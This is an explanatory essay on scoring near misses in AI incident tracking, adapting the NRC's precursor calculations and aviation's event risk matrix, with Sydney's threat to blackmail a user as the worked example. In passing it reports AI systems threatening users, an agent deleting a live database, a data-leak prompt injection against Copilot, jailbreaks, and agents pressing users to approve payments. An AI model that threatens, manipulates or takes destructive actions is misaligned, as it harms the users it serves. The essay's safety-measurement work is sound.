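The calculation gives no credit for luck. Analysts treat whatever failed as failed, and assume that whatever worked could still have failed at its usual rate. Suppose a plant loses its outside power and one of its two backup generators doesn't start. The other one does, and nobody is hurt. If that generator fails 2% of the time and the last source of cooling, a steam-driven pump, fails 5% of the time, then:

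CCDP = 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

The event is a significant precursor, even though the second generator started without trouble. Now suppose the first generator is broken for a month in which the outside power never fails. If the chance of losing outside power in any month is 0.25%, the two probabilities are:

CCDP = 0.0025 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0000025

CDP = 0.0025 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00000005

The difference is about 2.5 in a million, just enough to count as a precursor. These figures are invented, and the NRC's models also account for faults that disable both generators together.

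Real events have scored higher. In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cracked nozzles, a damaged reactor vessel head and possible faults in its emergency cooling. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives this combination a value of 6 in 1,000, although the core was never damaged. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* cites an NRC estimate that another fire disabling as much equipment as the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama would have a 39% chance of causing core damage.

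The programme's screening process also addresses the worry that collecting low-harm events produces too much noise. The NRC drops about 85% of plants' event reports at the first stage, using a written list of criteria such as whether a safety system failed. Analysts review only the rest, and can often dismiss those too after a short calculation. A chatbot developer could use similar criteria, such as whether the user provoked the episode, whether it got past a filter and whether the model had access to any tools.

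### Why nobody can do this for a chatbot yet

To copy the calculation, an analyst would need the probability that a persona episode leads to serious harm. For an AI agent that threatens its user, the analyst might multiply the probabilities that the agent acts on the threat, that the user doesn't stop it, and that no outside check, such as a bank's, stops it either. If each is 1%, the result is one in a million, just enough to count as a precursor on the NRC's scale, but if each is 10%, the result is one in a thousand, which counts as a significant precursor. Nobody knows which guess is closer, so the same episode could receive either rating.

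Better data would narrow the range, but there is also no accepted model of the steps from a chatbot episode to serious harm. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can lose its cooling, and they agree that core damage is the outcome to avoid. A chatbot's threat could lead to blackmail, to a suicide or, far more often, to nothing. In the most relevant measurement, a laboratory study found that a model's drift from its usual character predicted harmful answers one turn later, but a harmful answer is still far from an accident.

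Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. An agent trying to get a payment approved might talk the user into approving it, so the first failure would make the second more likely. Reactors have common causes of failure too, but the NRC has methods for estimating them and has over 900 precursors since 1969 to draw on. A chatbot can also change with every update, which would make old failure rates unreliable.

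Some parts of the chain can be measured. A developer could test how often users approve a harmful payment when an agent asks them to, and the result would be useful even without a figure for the whole chain.

### Aviation's two questions

Airlines have a simpler method, event risk classification, which needs judgements but no calculated probabilities. An industry working group called Aviation Risk Management Solutions developed it, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, describes it in *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024).

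The assessor judges what the most credible outcome would have been if the event had escalated into an accident, and how effective the remaining barriers were between the event and that accident. These judgments determine a value in a matrix.

| Most credible outcome | Barriers effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, or three or more deaths | 50 | 102 | 500 | 2,500 |
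| Major: one or two deaths, several serious injuries or major damage | 10 | 21 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The most credible outcome may be milder than the worst one. If a taxiing airliner brakes to avoid a van, the worst outcome might be a fire that kills everyone on board, but a dented engine and a few bruises are more credible. Values rise steeply towards the top right, so a serious near miss stands out among hundreds of trivial reports. Airlines can also add up the values to see whether risk is growing.

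The actual outcome affects the value only as evidence about the barriers. The European Risk Classification Scheme likewise scores an occurrence's safety risk "and not its actual outcome" (ICAO, 2021). The scheme is part of EU law under a delegated regulation cited in *GUIDE Classification des risques*, a guide from the French Ministère de la Transition écologique et solidaire.

ICAO lists several limits of the method. It was meant only for aviation, and users first need a barrier model, a description of what stands between an event and an accident in their own operation. Judging how well barriers would work remains partly subjective, even for experts. The method also assumes that accidents develop one step after another, and nobody has reviewed it since 2010.

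### Sydney as a chat product and as an agent

No barrier model for chatbots exists, so the ratings below are only an illustration. They cover two versions of an event in which Sydney threatened to blackmail and hack Seth Lazar, then deleted the threat. The first version is the real event, which took place in a chat window. In the second, the same words come from an agent that can send email from Lazar's account and make payments for him, but does neither.

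| | Chat product | Agent with email and payment access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Realised harm | A threat, with no documented injury or loss | The same |
| Most credible outcome (judgement) | Minor: a user needs some support for distress | Major: a user loses a job or their savings |
| Remaining barriers (judgement) | Limited | Minimal |
| Value | 4 | 100 |

The value goes from 4 to 100 while the realised harm stays the same. On the MIT scale, the hand rating would be 2 in both versions.

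For the chat product, rating the outcome as minor is a judgement about what could have followed. Sydney had no means of hacking anyone or sending private information to others, so the remaining harm was distress. A rater who thinks first of a user in crisis might consider suicide the most credible outcome, and the value would then be 21. Rating the remaining barriers as "limited" is also a judgement. Lazar had already seen the words when they were deleted, so the main barrier left was the user's ability to close the window. A rater who considers that enough would choose "effective" and get a 2.

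To call the agent's outcome "major", a scorer has to judge that a lost job or lost savings is comparable to major damage to an aircraft, and that such a loss is the most credible result. The aviation method provides no basis for that comparison. The second judgement is easier to support, because an inbox contains plenty of material for blackmail and the agent has the means to send it. Nothing shows that Sydney would have carried out its threats, but under this method the scorer starts by assuming that the event escalated.

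The barriers are "minimal" if the agent acts without asking and only a spending limit and the bank's fraud checks could stop it. If the user had to approve every email and payment, the barriers might be "effective" and the value 10. With no limits or checks, the value would be 500. The fact that an agent happened not to act shouldn't count as a barrier, just as the NRC gives no credit for the generator that happened to start.

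Reasonable judgements therefore give scores from 2 to 21 for the chat product and from 10 to 500 for the agent. These ranges overlap, so a pessimistic assessor can score the chat product higher than an optimistic assessor scores the agent. A tracker that published such scores would have to publish the reasons for them too. It also shouldn't claim that the agent is 25 times as dangerous as the chat product, because the working group chose these numbers for aircraft.

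Requiring a credible outcome excludes the most extreme ratings, such as one that treats Sydney's talk of nuclear codes as a step towards a nuclear attack.

The rating depends almost entirely on which tools the software had and who had to approve their use, so a record needs to include both. A news story about a chatbot's threats may well leave them out.

### Whether near misses predict accidents

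The idea that small failures warn of large ones comes in large part from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 Heinrich wrote that for every workplace accident that caused a major injury, there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that preventing accidents at the bottom would prevent a proportionate number at the top.

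The ratio is poorly supported. The safety engineer Fred Manuele has pointed out that nobody can check it because Heinrich's original records are not available. The ratio also mixes accidents with different causes. Preventing slips and cut fingers does little to prevent an explosion. BP's refinery in Texas City had a good record on personal injuries before an explosion there killed 15 people in 2005. A panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its industrial processes were safe.

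A weaker version of the claim has more support. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 American mining sites and found that less severe incidents at a site were associated with a higher probability of a later death there. This suggests that minor events are some indication of how dangerous a site is, though it doesn't establish a fixed ratio.

Near misses seem most informative when they share a mechanism with the accident. In September 1977 a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open, and operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power and survived. Eighteen months later, at Three Mile Island, a relief valve on a reactor from the same manufacturer stuck open, the operators made the same mistake, and part of the core melted. This is only one pair of events, and people noticed it because of the accident. Pairing Sydney with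 later failures has the same weakness. But the two reactor events are much more alike than events that share only a theme such as hostility.

Analysts have studied over 900 precursors in the NRC's record, but Three Mile Island is the only accident in that period with severe core damage at an American commercial plant. One accident is far too few to show how well precursors predict accidents or to test whether the calculated probabilities are right.

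For chatbots, this evidence supports looking for episodes that share a mechanism with a possible catastrophe, such as an agent that ignores a refusal or an instruction that overrides safety training. It counts against using the number of rude replies to judge the risk of a catastrophe.

### Why people discount near misses

A near miss can make people less careful, even when it is a good warning. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of a spacecraft project. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and much higher than the one whose mission failed. In a related experiment, people who knew of earlier near misses chose a riskier course of action.

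NASA had already shown the same tendency outside the laboratory. Pieces of insulating foam had hit space shuttles on many flights without causing a disaster, and managers came to regard the strikes as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a foam strike led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people became more complacent when a near miss looked like a disaster that hadn't happened, and more cautious when it looked like one that almost had. A tracker entry that reads only "no harm reported" encourages complacency. Adding "the agent had access to the user's email, and no approval step was in place" might encourage caution, though nobody appears to have tested this with AI incidents.

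### Near misses in AI records

Other high-risk industries routinely look for near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does so for AI. Existing trackers have parts of such a system, such as the OECD form's option to select both "incident" and "serious hazard". The simplest improvement would be to add separate fields for realised and potential severity, with reasons for the potential rating. People who want a score that measures only harm could then use the realised severity field.

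*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach for AI agents, with 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 2026. It separates events that had consequences for a real party from those in which somebody only demonstrated that a failure was possible. The first group includes a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database in 2025. The second includes an email that could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, because no customer is known to have lost any. Of the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, 81 (24%) involved actual harm.

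The registry also requires each record to describe the mechanism of the failure, including how much autonomy the agent had, which tools it could use, what set off the failure and whether a safeguard held. According to Kumar and colleagues, the OECD monitor, the AIAAIC repository and the MIT tracker don't explicitly require such information, and the AIID covers it only partly, through optional classifications. If a source doesn't establish a fact, the record marks it as missing. This suits persona episodes because their causes are often unclear, and marking a cause as unknown is more useful than guessing.

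But requiring a field doesn't make the information for it available. Raters need information on safeguards to judge the remaining barriers, and it was so patchy that Kumar and colleagues left it out of their statistics. The registry also seems to contain few accidental near misses. Of its 92 safety failures that no attacker triggered, 87 caused realised harm, whereas in aviation harmless events far outnumber accidents. The difference is most likely because an agent's harmless mistakes rarely become public.

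Many persona episodes would fall outside the registry. It covers failures that involve something specific to agents, such as tool use, and excludes ordinary jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules) when they produce only text and no concrete failure of a security or safety control. It would probably include Gemini's deletion of files but not Roose's conversation.

People who see near misses have reasons not to report them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* argues that a voluntary system won't work if companies fear that their reports will lead to fines. Systems for learning from incidents therefore usually need to be separate from those for holding companies to account. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, from pilots to airport staff. Coverage can be good when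 reporting is routine. One study estimated that the agency's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft.

AI developers could have a similar channel for employees and contractors, alongside mandatory reports of serious harm. But voluntary reports can't show how common a failure is. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA's voluntary aviation system comes with a warning about this, because the number of reports depends on people's willingness to file them. If reports of threats from chatbots rose, it could be because the chatbots were behaving worse or because staff were reporting more conscientiously.

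According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. That month, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites and described the effects as minimal. Each company chose its own cases and format, so outsiders can't use the reports to compare the companies or to work out how many near misses went unpublished.
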